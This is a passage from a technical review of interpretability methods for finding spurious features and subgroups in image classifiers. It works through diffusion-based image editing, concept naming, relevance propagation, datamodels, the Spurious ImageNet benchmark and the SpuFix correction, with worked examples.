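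The protocol was not meant to identify legitimate subgroups. A component for red bell peppers would count as "not spurious", and so would a component that nobody could interpret.

### Editing photographs with a diffusion model

DiG-IN, the method of Augustin and colleagues, generates more realistic images with a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears, usually guided by text. DiG-IN's sampling procedure always produces the same image from the same noise and encoded text. DiG-IN can therefore compute how changing either input would affect α, and it adjusts these inputs instead of the pixels. The result usually looks like a photograph even if the classifier is not robust, because the diffusion model rarely produces meaningless noise patterns.

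DiG-IN can also change a component's contribution in an existing photograph x₀:

1. Find the noise and settings with which the diffusion model reproduces x₀.
2. Mark the class object with a mask S, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
3. Adjust the noise and encoded text to maximise α(x) − c‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖², where c sets how strongly to penalise changes to the object.

A second penalty of the same form applies to the compressed version of the image that the diffusion model works on. To lower the contribution, DiG-IN minimises α and keeps the penalties.

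Augustin and colleagues did this for components that the labelling protocol had marked as spurious: water and foam for "great white shark", a jet of water for "fireboat", flowers for "cabbage butterfly" and branches with leaves for "indri", a kind of lemur. Changing the spurious feature often changed the classifier's confidence considerably, while the animal or boat stayed nearly the same. (The paper is inconsistent about the starting images, which it describes as training images in one place and as generated images in another.)

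The grey-image method shows what can raise α when nothing else is in the picture, while editing a photograph shows what raises or lowers it in an ordinary scene. Editing also makes it easier to see what the component responds to, because two versions of one photograph differ in far fewer ways than five separate photographs do.

The edits are biased toward the background, because the penalty protects the object and forces most changes elsewhere. Even if a component responded mainly to the shark, DiG-IN would still favor changes to the water that raise α. Augustin and colleagues tested eight single neurons, four of which Singla and Feizi's study had marked as spurious and four as genuine. They used the same kind of edits to increase each neuron's activation, then used a variant of GradCAM to measure how much of the heat fell outside the object. The share was 0.77 to 0.86 for the spurious neurons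 and 0.31 to 0.50 for the genuine ones. They acknowledge that the penalty raises the share for genuine neurons too. The two sets are still clearly separated, but a single edited photograph with a changed background is weak evidence that a component is spurious.

The diffusion model also limits what an edit can show. If the model never learned to generate an object, DiG-IN will not find a component's link to that object. And because the model learned from photographs in which some things usually occur together, adding foam to the sea might also change the light or the waves.

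### Names from language models

DIM, Zhang and colleagues' method that uses partial least squares, automates the last step and describes the meaning in words. To name a direction w in CLIP's space, DIM adds w to the embedding t of a phrase such as "a photo of aquatic mammals" and rescales the sum to length 1. It then retrieves the closest images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images, and asks ChatGPT to summarise their captions.

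Zhang and colleagues could compare the retrieved images with known subgroups because CIFAR-100 has them. In the class "large man-made outdoor things", one direction retrieved bridges and another retrieved roads, both of which are real subgroups. When they replaced partial least squares with PCA, one set of results mixed bridges and water. A caption such as "bridge over a river" would describe these images correctly but would not show whether the direction stands for the bridge or the river.

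They also applied DIM to Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious features. For "balance beam", the summaries included "a group of little kids playing" and "the women's uneven bars event". Both are plausible, since children and gymnastics competitions often appear in such photographs. But Hard ImageNet has no subgroup labels to check them against, and the summaries describe captions from LAION rather than the class's training images.

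These names are less convincing because the search includes the class phrase. If t and w both have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum is 45 degrees from each, so half of the search depends on the class name. Even a random direction in place of w would probably retrieve images related to the class, and ChatGPT could summarise those just as fluently. Naming random directions with the same procedure would show how much of a name comes from w.

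### Choosing the names first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order. Their language-anchored decomposition (LAD) chooses the names first and then looks for a direction to match each one. It works as follows for a class:

1. A language model proposes 25 visible properties in two or three words each, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove the class name, vague words and near-duplicates.
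2. For each of 49 positions in an image, LAD draws a small red circle there and measures how well CLIP matches the marked image to "a photo of" each property. The results form a matrix S, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each name.
3. LAD keeps S fixed and finds the non-negative directions W that minimise ½‖Ā − SWᵀ‖², where Ā contains the classifier's activations at the same positions.

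Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization learns both matrices, whereas fixing S gives every column of W a name from the start. But if two names have nearly identical columns in S, the reconstruction depends almost entirely on the sum of their directions, so the data don't determine how to split that sum between the two names. When LAD explains a new image, it keeps W fixed and estimates new amounts from the activations alone. The resulting map shows where the activations resemble the direction for "pointy ears", which may not be where CLIP would find pointy ears.

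Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34. They measured how quickly the prediction recovered as they added the most important parts (insertion) and how far it deteriorated as they removed them (deletion). Higher scores are better on both measures. LAD had the best insertion score, 0.973, compared with 0.952 for FACE. The table gives deletion scores, including those for 364 scene classes in Places365 and for two medical collections.

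| Images | LAD | FACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.828 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.954 | 0.863 | 0.850 |
| Skin lesions | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.366 |

When Akash and colleagues let LAD learn S instead of fixing it, the ImageNet deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language determines which directions LAD finds. The result shows that the CLIP maps make a difference, but it doesn't show that the names are right. Swapping the names "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar after the fit would leave every score the same, because none of the scores depends on the words. A better control would be to fit the activations with names from an unrelated class. They report neither such a control nor a check of the names by people.

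Akash and colleagues' own examples show that LAD can get a high insertion score even when it places names on the wrong part of an image. On skin lesions, it scored 0.980, but many names landed on the lesion's border or the surrounding skin. "Fluid filled", for instance, formed a ring around a vascular lesion. On a vision transformer, it scored 0.98, but "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded", which is not a visible property, marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. The researchers report the skin-lesion problem as a limitation, but they attribute the transformer result to how transformers process images rather than to LAD.

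LAD is also poorly suited to finding unexpected subgroups, because the language model generates the list of properties from the class name. The list can include typical surroundings, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball. But if it doesn't include "feeder" for hummingbirds, no direction will have that name, and the activations due to feeders will be spread over directions with other names.

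### Testing a name

A language model can produce a fluent name for almost any set of images, so fluency is no evidence that the name is correct. Researchers can test a name by treating it as a prediction that new images that fit it will score high on the component and new images that don't will score low.

Augustin and colleagues used generated images to find names for single neurons. For each neuron, they used an image-describing model to list the objects in the five training images that activated it most. They then generated eight images of each object from the phrase "a photograph of [object]" and measured how strongly these activated the neuron. For several neurons the best name was "water", but the generated images of water activated them much less than the top training images did.

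The researchers then used DiG-IN to increase the activation, and the new images activated the neuron more strongly than even the top training images did. Each of four such neurons responded strongly only to its own kind of water. "Water" correctly described what the top images had in common but was too broad to predict the activations.

The same approach could show what component 2 of "hummingbird" stands for. If α were high for photographs of red flowers and low for photographs of feeders without red or flower-like parts, "feeder" would be the wrong name.

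## How is a subgroup's contribution to a prediction measured?

Knowing that a component of "hummingbird" stands for feeders does not tell us how much feeders matter to the classifier. That could mean how much the feeder in a photograph raises a trained network's "hummingbird" logit, which can be calculated from the network's activations and weights. It could also mean how much the training photographs with feeders affected the network's predictions. Measuring that effect requires training other networks without those photographs.

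### Contributions depend on a baseline

In NPCA's two-neuron example, the feeder neuron has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1, so it adds 4 to the logit compared with a photograph without a feeder, where its activation would be zero. Its α is only +2 because α compares the photograph with the average hummingbird photograph.

The baseline matters most for features the whole class shares. The bird, for example, adds 4 when measured from zero and nothing when measured from the class average. The baseline also matters for photographs that lack a feature. Measured from the class average, a photograph of a bird without a feeder has an α of −2 for the feeder component, although nothing in the picture is evidence against a hummingbird.

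Zero is not always the natural baseline either. If the feeder neuron had an activation of 1 on the average photograph of any class, one could reasonably say that a feeder adds 3. The difference between two photographs does not depend on the baseline. The gap between hummingbirds with and without a feeder is 4 whether it is measured from zero (4 − 0) or from the class average (2 − (−2)).

### Sensitivity scores and Sobol indices

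TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures sensitivity instead of contribution. As Bhusal and colleagues describe it, someone collects images of a concept, such as feeders, along with random other images, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction v at right angles to this classifier's boundary then represents the concept. An image's sensitivity is the rate at which the class logit rises as its activations move along v:

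sensitivity = ⟨gradient of the logit, v⟩

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) in an earlier layer and the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.2). The image's sensitivity is the dot product of the two, 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. For another image, with gradient (0.1, −0.3), it is 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18. If three of four images have positive sensitivity, the score is 75%.

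In the penultimate layer, the gradient is the same for every image because it is the list of class weights. With weights of 2 and 1 and a feeder direction of (0, 1), the sensitivity is 1 for all hummingbird photographs, including those without a feeder. The TCAV score is therefore 100%, and it would be the same if the feeder's weight were 0.01. The score in this layer can only be 0% or 100%, so it shows the sign of an effect but not its size. TCAV also needs example images of the concept, so it can only test subgroups that someone already suspects.

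Methods such as CRAFT and FACE use Sobol indices to rank the parts found by non-negative matrix factorization. They multiply the amount of each part in an image by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, compute the output y, and repeat this many times. The total Sobol index of part i is the variance that this part still causes, on average, while the others stay fixed, divided by the total variance:

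Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all other parts)] / Var(y)

Suppose an image shows a bird at a feeder, and the parts "bird" and "feeder" each add 4 to the logit. Then y = 4m₁ + 4m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. The two parts cause equal variance, so each gets an index of 0.5. If the bird added 6 and the feeder 2, the variances would be in the ratio 36 to 4, so the feeder's index would be 0.1 even though it supplies a quarter of the logit. Squaring also removes the sign, so a part that lowers the logit by 2 gets the same index as one that raises it by 2.

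The total indices add up to 1 only if the effects of the parts add up. Suppose there are two parts, each present or absent with equal probability, and the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Each part then has a total index of 2/3, and the two add up to 4/3 because both include the parts' joint effect.

The table compares the measures for the feeder in the two-neuron example.

| Measure | Bird at a feeder | Bird without a feeder |
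|---|---|---|
| Contribution from zero | 4 | 0 |
| α (from the class average) | +2 | −2 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Sobol index | 0.5 | 0 |

### Passing the score back through the layers

The logit splits exactly only in the penultimate layer. To get contributions in an earlier layer, researchers often use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a share called its relevance. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, give the basic rule, which without a small correction is

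Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Each neuron j divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their zᵢⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The image of the bird at a feeder has a logit of 8, of which LRP assigns 4 to the bird neuron and 4 to the feeder neuron. Suppose the feeder neuron gets 3 of its activation from a neuron for red surfaces and 1 from a neuron for flower shapes. Its relevance of 4 is split the same way, with 3 going to the red-surface neuron and 1 to the flower-shape neuron. An inactive neuron gets no relevance, so LRP in effect measures each neuron's contribution relative to zero activation.

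The shares can become very large when inputs nearly cancel. If one input supplies 10 and another −9, a relevance of 1 splits into 10 and −9. The usual correction adds a small number ε, with the same sign as the denominator, to keep the denominator away from zero, but this loses a little relevance. Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative inputs differently, and none is best overall. Heydari and colleagues got better results from the ε-rule when they removed or inserted parts of the activations, but they cite evaluations based on object location in which another rule did better. Relevance in an earlier layer therefore depends on the rule as well as the network, whereas α depends only on the network and the training images.

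### Directions with high relevance

PCA picks directions with high variance, even if the network ignores them. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, propose two methods that pick directions with high relevance instead. Both use an image's activations a and a second list c, in which each entry is a neuron's relevance divided by its activation, or zero if the neuron is inactive. So c gives the relevance per unit of activation. The relevance of a direction u of length 1 is

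R = (uᵀa)(uᵀc)

The relevances of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total relevance, much as NPCA's contributions add up to the logit.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction with the largest average relevance over the images of a class, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ], where E is the average over the images. If c equaled a, PRCA would be PCA without subtracting the average first.

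In the two-neuron example, PRCA's first direction is about (0.83, 0.56), a mixture of bird and feeder. It accounts for 5.7 of the class's average logit of 6. NPCA's first component is the feeder alone. PRCA does not subtract the class average, so its first directions represent whatever usually contributes to the class's logit, whether or not that contribution differs between images. PRCA is therefore useful for isolating the activations that matter for a class, but less useful for finding its subgroups.

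Subtracting the average activations would not by itself change this. If c is the same for every image, positive and negative deviations cancel, and every direction has an average relevance of zero. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average but also adds terms that reward directions along which a or c is large. The paper uses this version to train small networks to imitate a large one on a few classes, a task that does not involve subgroups. It reports higher accuracy than with existing layer-by-layer methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

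Chormai and colleagues tested the original PRCA by keeping only one direction and computing a heat map from it. They then removed square patches from the image, most relevant first, and tracked how quickly the class score fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve (lower is better). The first two networks classify 50 ImageNet classes, and the third classifies seven classes of scenes.

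| What was kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Most relevant neuron | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |

A single PRCA direction did about as well as all activations, and better on VGG16. One suggested explanation is that the PRCA direction leaves out signals against the class, which can hide weaker evidence for the class. PRCA's lead over PCA is clear on the ImageNet networks, but on the scenes it is much smaller than the reported error of up to 0.42. The comparison does not include NPCA, since the PCA tested here used neither the class weights nor the deviations from the class average.

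### Splitting a class's evidence into strategies

Chormai and colleagues' other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides all the activations of a layer into K groups of perpendicular directions, called subspaces. For each subspace k and each example n, it computes the relevance and replaces negative values with zero, which gives R⁺ₖₙ. DRSA then looks for the subspaces that maximise

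M⁰·⁵ₖ ( M²ₙ ( R⁺ₖₙ ) )

Mᵖ is a generalised average that raises every number to the power p, takes the mean, and then takes the p-th root.

The inner average, with p = 2, favours subspaces that are highly relevant to a few examples. Relevances of 4, 4, 0 and 0 average √8, or about 2.8, while four relevances of 2 average 2. The outer average, with p = 0.5, favours a balance between subspaces. Two subspaces that both score 4 average 4, while scores of 8 and 0 average 2. No formula gives the best subspaces, so DRSA starts from random ones and improves them in small steps, restoring the right angles between them after each step.

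The preference for high relevance on a few examples can pick out parts of images rather than subgroups of images, because each example is one position in an image. Chormai and colleagues used 20 random positions from each of 500 images per class, so a subspace can represent something that occupies a small part of every image. For "basketball", the four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball, all of which can appear in the same photograph. Finding subgroups would require checking whether some of these sources of evidence are relevant in only part of the class's images.

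To test DRSA, the researchers removed patches according to all four subspaces at once, so subspaces score better if they mark different places in the image. On VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, compared with 3.20 for a version that ignored relevance and 4.07 for random subspaces (lower is again better). On NFNet-F0, DRSA and the version without relevance tied at 1.96. Relevance may therefore add little in some networks, at least by this measure.

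A test on a known spurious feature is more informative about subgroups. Some photographs in the ImageNet class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, and VGG16 uses it as evidence for the class. One of DRSA's four subspaces separated images affected by the watermark from the others with an AUC of 0.909. SpRAy, an older method that clusters LRP heat maps, reached 0.842 with the best of its four clusters. Because a heat map records where the evidence is, SpRAy could work less well when a feature appears in a different place in each image.

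Chormai and colleagues then tried subtracting the watermark subspace's relevance from the "carton" logit. The subspace also contained other evidence, so they subtracted only the part above the class average:

max(0, Rₖ − E[Rₖ])

In effect, this moves the baseline from zero to the class average. One experiment used "carton" and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with it, such as "crate" and "envelope", with watermarks added to a quarter of the images outside "carton". The watermarks lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the excess relevance recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points, but that requires knowing about the watermark in advance and being able to add it to images.

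### Clustering by relevance

Other methods group whole images by how the network uses them. In *Class Introspection* (2021), Kage and Andreadis compute an explanation for every image, which lists how much each input value contributed to the prediction. They then cluster the explanations of all images predicted as the same class, and take several clusters as a sign of hidden subclasses. For example, the network could label red and green apples "apple" for different reasons. Kage and Andreadis report only preliminary results. Explanations over pixels have the same weakness as SpRAy's heat maps, because two identical feeders in different corners of a photograph produce very different lists.

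Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, avoid this by working on neurons. PCX proceeds as follows:

1. For every training image of a class, use LRP to compute the relevance of each neuron in a layer, added up over all positions in the image. This gives a list ν.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists, as GEORGE does with activations, so that each cloud i has a centre μᵢ.
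3. Treat each cloud as a "prediction strategy" and illustrate it with the training image closest to its centre.
4. Assign a new image to the strategy under which its list ν is most probable, and use ν − μᵢ to see which neurons are more or less relevant than usual.

In the two-neuron example, the relevance lists are (4, 0) for a bird without a feeder and (4, 4) for a bird with one. PCX could separate these into two strategies with the same evidence from the bird but different evidence from the feeder. In the penultimate layer, LRP gives each neuron its activation times its class weight, apart from the ε correction, so PCX clusters the same weighted activations ψ(x) that NPCA splits into directions using PCA.

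Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with plain activations on 20 ImageNet classes. For "coverage", they took eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, built one prototype for each, and counted how often new images were closest to their own class's prototype. "Outlier detection" measures how well the prototypes identify images from other classes of the same family. "Stability" measures how similar the prototypes stay when they are built from different subsets of the images. The table gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order. Higher scores are better.

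| Measure | Relevances (LRP) | Activations (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |

Relevances did far better at separating related classes, though their prototypes were less stable in two of the three networks. But the coverage test uses known classes rather than subgroups within one class, which may give relevance an unfair advantage. Suppose two images have the same activations, (2, 2), but the network puts them in different classes, with weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2). If LRP splits the logit of each image's predicted class, their relevances are (4, 2) and (2, 4), which differ only because the classifier assigned the images to different classes. Images within one class share the same weights, so relevance would not have this advantage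 in separating subgroups.

The evidence for subgroups comes from examples. In "carton", PCX found a group of photographs of cats sitting in boxes, in which the network used features of the cat as evidence for the box. Increasing the number of clouds gave this group its own prototype. Other prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". Some showed dogs with tennis balls, or wolves and lynxes behind fences. Several classes, including "milk can", had a group of blurred, low-resolution images.

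Choosing the number of clouds remains a problem, and using more clouds made the prototypes less stable. Dreyer and colleagues also warn that estimates of a cloud's shape become unreliable with few images. This is a serious limit for rare subgroups, because the covariance matrix that describes a cloud's shape in 512 dimensions has over 130,000 separate entries, far more than there are images in a class.

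Heydari and colleagues applied PCX to networks that detect cars and mark flooded areas in drone photographs. With four clouds, the detected cars fell into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a blurry group that made up 11% of the training examples. In one case, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the prediction as unusual because a neuron associated with the side windows of white vehicles had exceptionally high relevance.

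The paper concludes that the network developed four strategies for detecting cars, but the number of clouds was set to four in advance. The relevances also came from the beginning of the network, where neurons typically respond to simple properties such as colour. This could explain why the groups differ mainly in colour. A deeper layer might have divided the cars by type or viewing angle.

### The effect of training images

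None of these measures shows which training images made the network rely on feeders. One could remove the roughly 200 hummingbird photographs with a clear feeder, retrain the network and compare the predictions. Retraining for every possible group would be impractical, so *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a regression to predict the results.

A datamodel belongs to a single image x, and building one takes three steps:

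1. Draw many random subsets of the training set and train a new network on each.
2. For each network, record the margin on x, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
3. Use linear regression to predict the margin from which training images were in the subset.

The regression gives one coefficient for each training image:

margin(x) ≈ θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼ · (1 if training image j was included, otherwise 0)

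A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero. Suppose the constant θ₀ is 1 and x shows a hummingbird at a feeder. A training photograph of another hummingbird at a feeder has a coefficient of 0.5, one of a hummingbird at a flower has 0.1, and a differently labeled photograph of a feeder has −0.3. The predicted margin is 1.3 with all three photographs in the training set and 0.8 without the first.

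Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For new random subsets, they averaged the actual margin over 100 networks trained on each subset, and these averages had a correlation above 0.99 with the predicted margins. When they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs. For about half of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image on average.

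### From training images to subgroups

The coefficients of a datamodel can also stand in for activations. Two images with similar coefficients depend on the same training images, so they probably belong to the same subgroup. Ilyas and colleagues clustered the datamodels within each CIFAR-10 class and found groups of similar-looking images, though their only evidence is example images.

They then ran PCA on the datamodels of all 50,000 training images. Each component is a weighted combination of training images, and an image scores high on a component if its prediction depends on that combination. The images at one end of a component shared features such as pose and colouring. Those at the other end had either the same feature and a different label, or the same label and a different feature. The components also gave similar groups of images in the test set, which the PCA had not used.

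To check that the components reflected how networks learn, the researchers picked three at random from the first 50. For each one, they removed the training images with the largest positive weights, trained new networks, and measured the margin on three sets of test images:

- For the 100 images with the highest scores on the component, the margin fell.
- For the 100 images with the lowest scores, it rose.
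- For the whole test set, it hardly changed.

Removing the training images with the largest negative weights had the opposite effects, and removing more images made the effects larger. This is strong evidence that these components identify test images that depend on particular training images. It does not show that the images form a subgroup with a property we can name, and three components are a small sample.

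The PCA also covered all classes together, so some components may separate classes rather than subgroups within a class. Ilyas and colleagues found that ten components captured at least 90% of the variance in a network's penultimate activations, while 500 captured only about half of the variance in the datamodels. They take this as a sign that datamodels contain richer information. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and neural collapse would make the differences between them account for most of the variance in the activations. Running PCA on one class at a time, as NPCA does, removes those differences.

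*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park et al., 2022) uses datamodels to find subgroups that matter under one training method but not another. For each test image, it computes one datamodel per training method and subtracts from the first the part that points in the same direction as the second. PCA on what remains finds combinations of training images that matter only to the first method. Applied to networks trained with and without random cropping and flipping, it found a subgroup of spiders on webs. Adding a web to random images raised the confidence in "spider" by 15% on average for networks trained with cropping and flipping, and by 1% for the others.

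### How datamodels differ from α

Datamodels take far more computation than α. NPCA needs one trained network, its activations on about 1,300 images per class, and one PCA per class. Each of Ilyas and colleagues' networks took about 17 seconds to train on one processor, so training 300,000 would take about a week on eight processors. They also trained nearly three million more networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of other sizes. CIFAR-10's images are small, and its training set is about 26 times smaller than ImageNet's.

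α describes one particular network, whereas a datamodel describes the average result of a training procedure, so a single network trained that way may differ from that average. A datamodel also predicts the correct class's margin over other classes, which can change even if the correct class's logit stays the same.

Even if α for feeders is high, removing the hummingbird photographs with feeders might not change a given prediction, because the network might recognise the bird just as well without them. A datamodel could predict the effect of removing them, but it could not attribute that effect to the feeder, because the network would also have 200 fewer hummingbird photographs to train on. One way to separate the two effects would be to remove 200 hummingbird photographs without feeders instead and compare the change in the margin.

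## Do the discovered subgroups change what classifiers predict on new images?

A component's α, its contribution to the class logit, can be high for feeders. This doesn't show whether a feeder alone would make a network predict "hummingbird", because the feeders in the class's training photographs always appear with a bird. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected new photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object and checked how classifiers label them.

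### Feeders, graffiti and water jets

In a spurious class extension, a network predicts a class for images that don't contain the class's object. Networks labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus or other plants "koala".

Networks label fountains "fireboat" because of the water jets, which are a spurious shared feature. Such errors are easier to notice because "fountain" is also an ImageNet class, so they lower the measured accuracy on it.

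One feature can cause both failures. In the training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in the class "hummingbird", but they have parts that imitate flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees. The networks labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class and no hummingbird was present. They also labelled a grasshopper among leaves "koala". In these cases, the spurious feature affected the prediction more than the insect in the picture did.

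### Collecting the test images

The photographs came mainly from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million images. For their first examples, the researchers sorted the collection by α and checked the top 625 images that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image only if it did not contain the class object and three ordinary classifiers also assigned it to the class. This left between 77 ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car") images per class. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so they added some from Flickr.

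They then built a larger dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with a looser rule:

1. Choose 100 spurious components, each from a different class.
2. For each component, keep the OpenImages photographs that at least two of four classifiers assign to the class. The four are the robust ResNet50 and three ordinary networks: ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B.
3. Sort these photographs by α.
4. Have two people inspect the top-ranked ones, and keep 75 that both agree show the spurious feature and no class object.

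Step 2 puts the four selecting networks at a disadvantage, because a photograph enters the dataset only if at least two of them got it wrong. The robust ResNet50 has a further disadvantage, because the ranking uses that network's own α. The dataset also can't be used to measure how often a feeder causes the error, because step 2 leaves out photographs of feeders that most of the four networks labelled correctly.

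The images do not fool every classifier. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) shows images from the "hummingbird" set that a classifier labelled "sulphur butterfly". That is expected if two votes out of four are enough. The paper proposes generating images with a diffusion model instead and reports that these fool different classifiers more consistently.

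### What the scores measure

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues compared the 75 images with ImageNet test images that do contain the class object. They scored each network by AUC. For hummingbirds, this is the chance that the network gives a random photograph of a hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of a feeder. A network that ignores feeders should score 1. The mAUC is the mean AUC over all 100 classes. The table gives results from the 2023 version of the paper. ImageNet-1k is the usual collection with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a larger one with about 21,000.

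| Network | Trained on | Test accuracy | mAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 (selecting) | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet50 of Singla and Feizi | ImageNet-1k | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-B (selecting) | ImageNet-1k | 84.4% | 0.802 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
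| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5, another transformer | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |

Using a network to select the images seems to have hurt its score little compared with closely related networks. ConvNeXt-B was used in the selection and ConvNeXt-L was not, but their scores are almost the same. The two robust networks also have similar scores. However, related networks probably make similar mistakes, so the selection may also have hurt the scores of related networks that were not used in it.

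The robust network did especially badly on some classes. Its AUC was 0.279 for "flagpole", where the spurious feature is the US flag. A flag without a pole therefore usually got a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole. The network's low accuracy may explain part of its low mAUC, because it often gives real class objects low probabilities, which also lowers the AUC.

A network can have a high AUC and still make many errors. If every hummingbird had a "hummingbird" probability of 0.9 and every feeder 0.6, the AUC would be 1, but the network would still label every feeder "hummingbird". For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled 71% of the handwriting images "quill" (the paper also gives the figure as 76%). For "puck", with an AUC of 0.69, the share was 100%. The puck is tiny or invisible in many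 training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned to recognise it and relies on the players and the rink.

### Is the data or the model responsible?

NPCA found these features in one robust network, but they also affect networks with very different designs. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training set is mainly responsible. Some of this transfer is built in for the three ordinary networks used to select the images, because an image was included only if at least one of them voted for it. Networks not used in the selection provide better evidence, and all of those trained only on ImageNet-1k scored well below 1.

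The association between flags and flagpoles comes from the training images, but the network's design and training procedure also seem to affect how much it relies on that association. ResNet50 and ResNet101 were trained on the same images, and ResNet101 is more accurate, yet its mAUC is 0.748, compared with 0.851 for ResNet50.

Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the mAUC of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910. It probably helps because that collection has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network can learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes usually undid a little of the benefit. The mAUC of ViT-B, for example, fell from 0.931 to 0.917. Two Swin transformers improved, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898, although the paper's text groups them with the networks that got worse. After fine-tuning,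 some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bakery", remained difficult, with AUCs as low as 0.5.

### Removing a component's contribution

If feeders raise the logit through a known component, subtracting that component's contribution should reduce the errors. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix. It computes a new logit for each affected class:

f_SpuFix(x) = f(x) − Σₗ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum covers only the components that people marked as spurious. SpuFix does not change negative contributions, because they may represent something else. The table shows SpuFix applied to the two-neuron example, where one neuron responds to birds and the other to feeders.

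| Image | Feeder α | Original logit | Logit with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no feeder | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bird at a feeder | +2 | 8 | 6 |
| Feeder, no bird | +2 | 4 | 2 |

The empty feeder no longer has the same logit as the bird. It still has a logit of 2 because SpuFix removes only the feeder's contribution above the class average, and half of the class's training images show a feeder. If only 15% did, α would be +3.4 and the empty feeder's logit would be 0.6. SpuFix therefore removes more of a feature's effect when the feature is rare in the class.

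### Applying SpuFix to other networks

Another network has different neurons, so the original eigenvector means nothing there. SpuFix instead looks for a matching direction b in the other network's weighted activations ψ̃(x). This is the direction of length 1 along which the class's training images vary most closely with the original α:

b = Σᵢ (ψ̃(xᵢ) − ψ̄) α(xᵢ), divided by its own length

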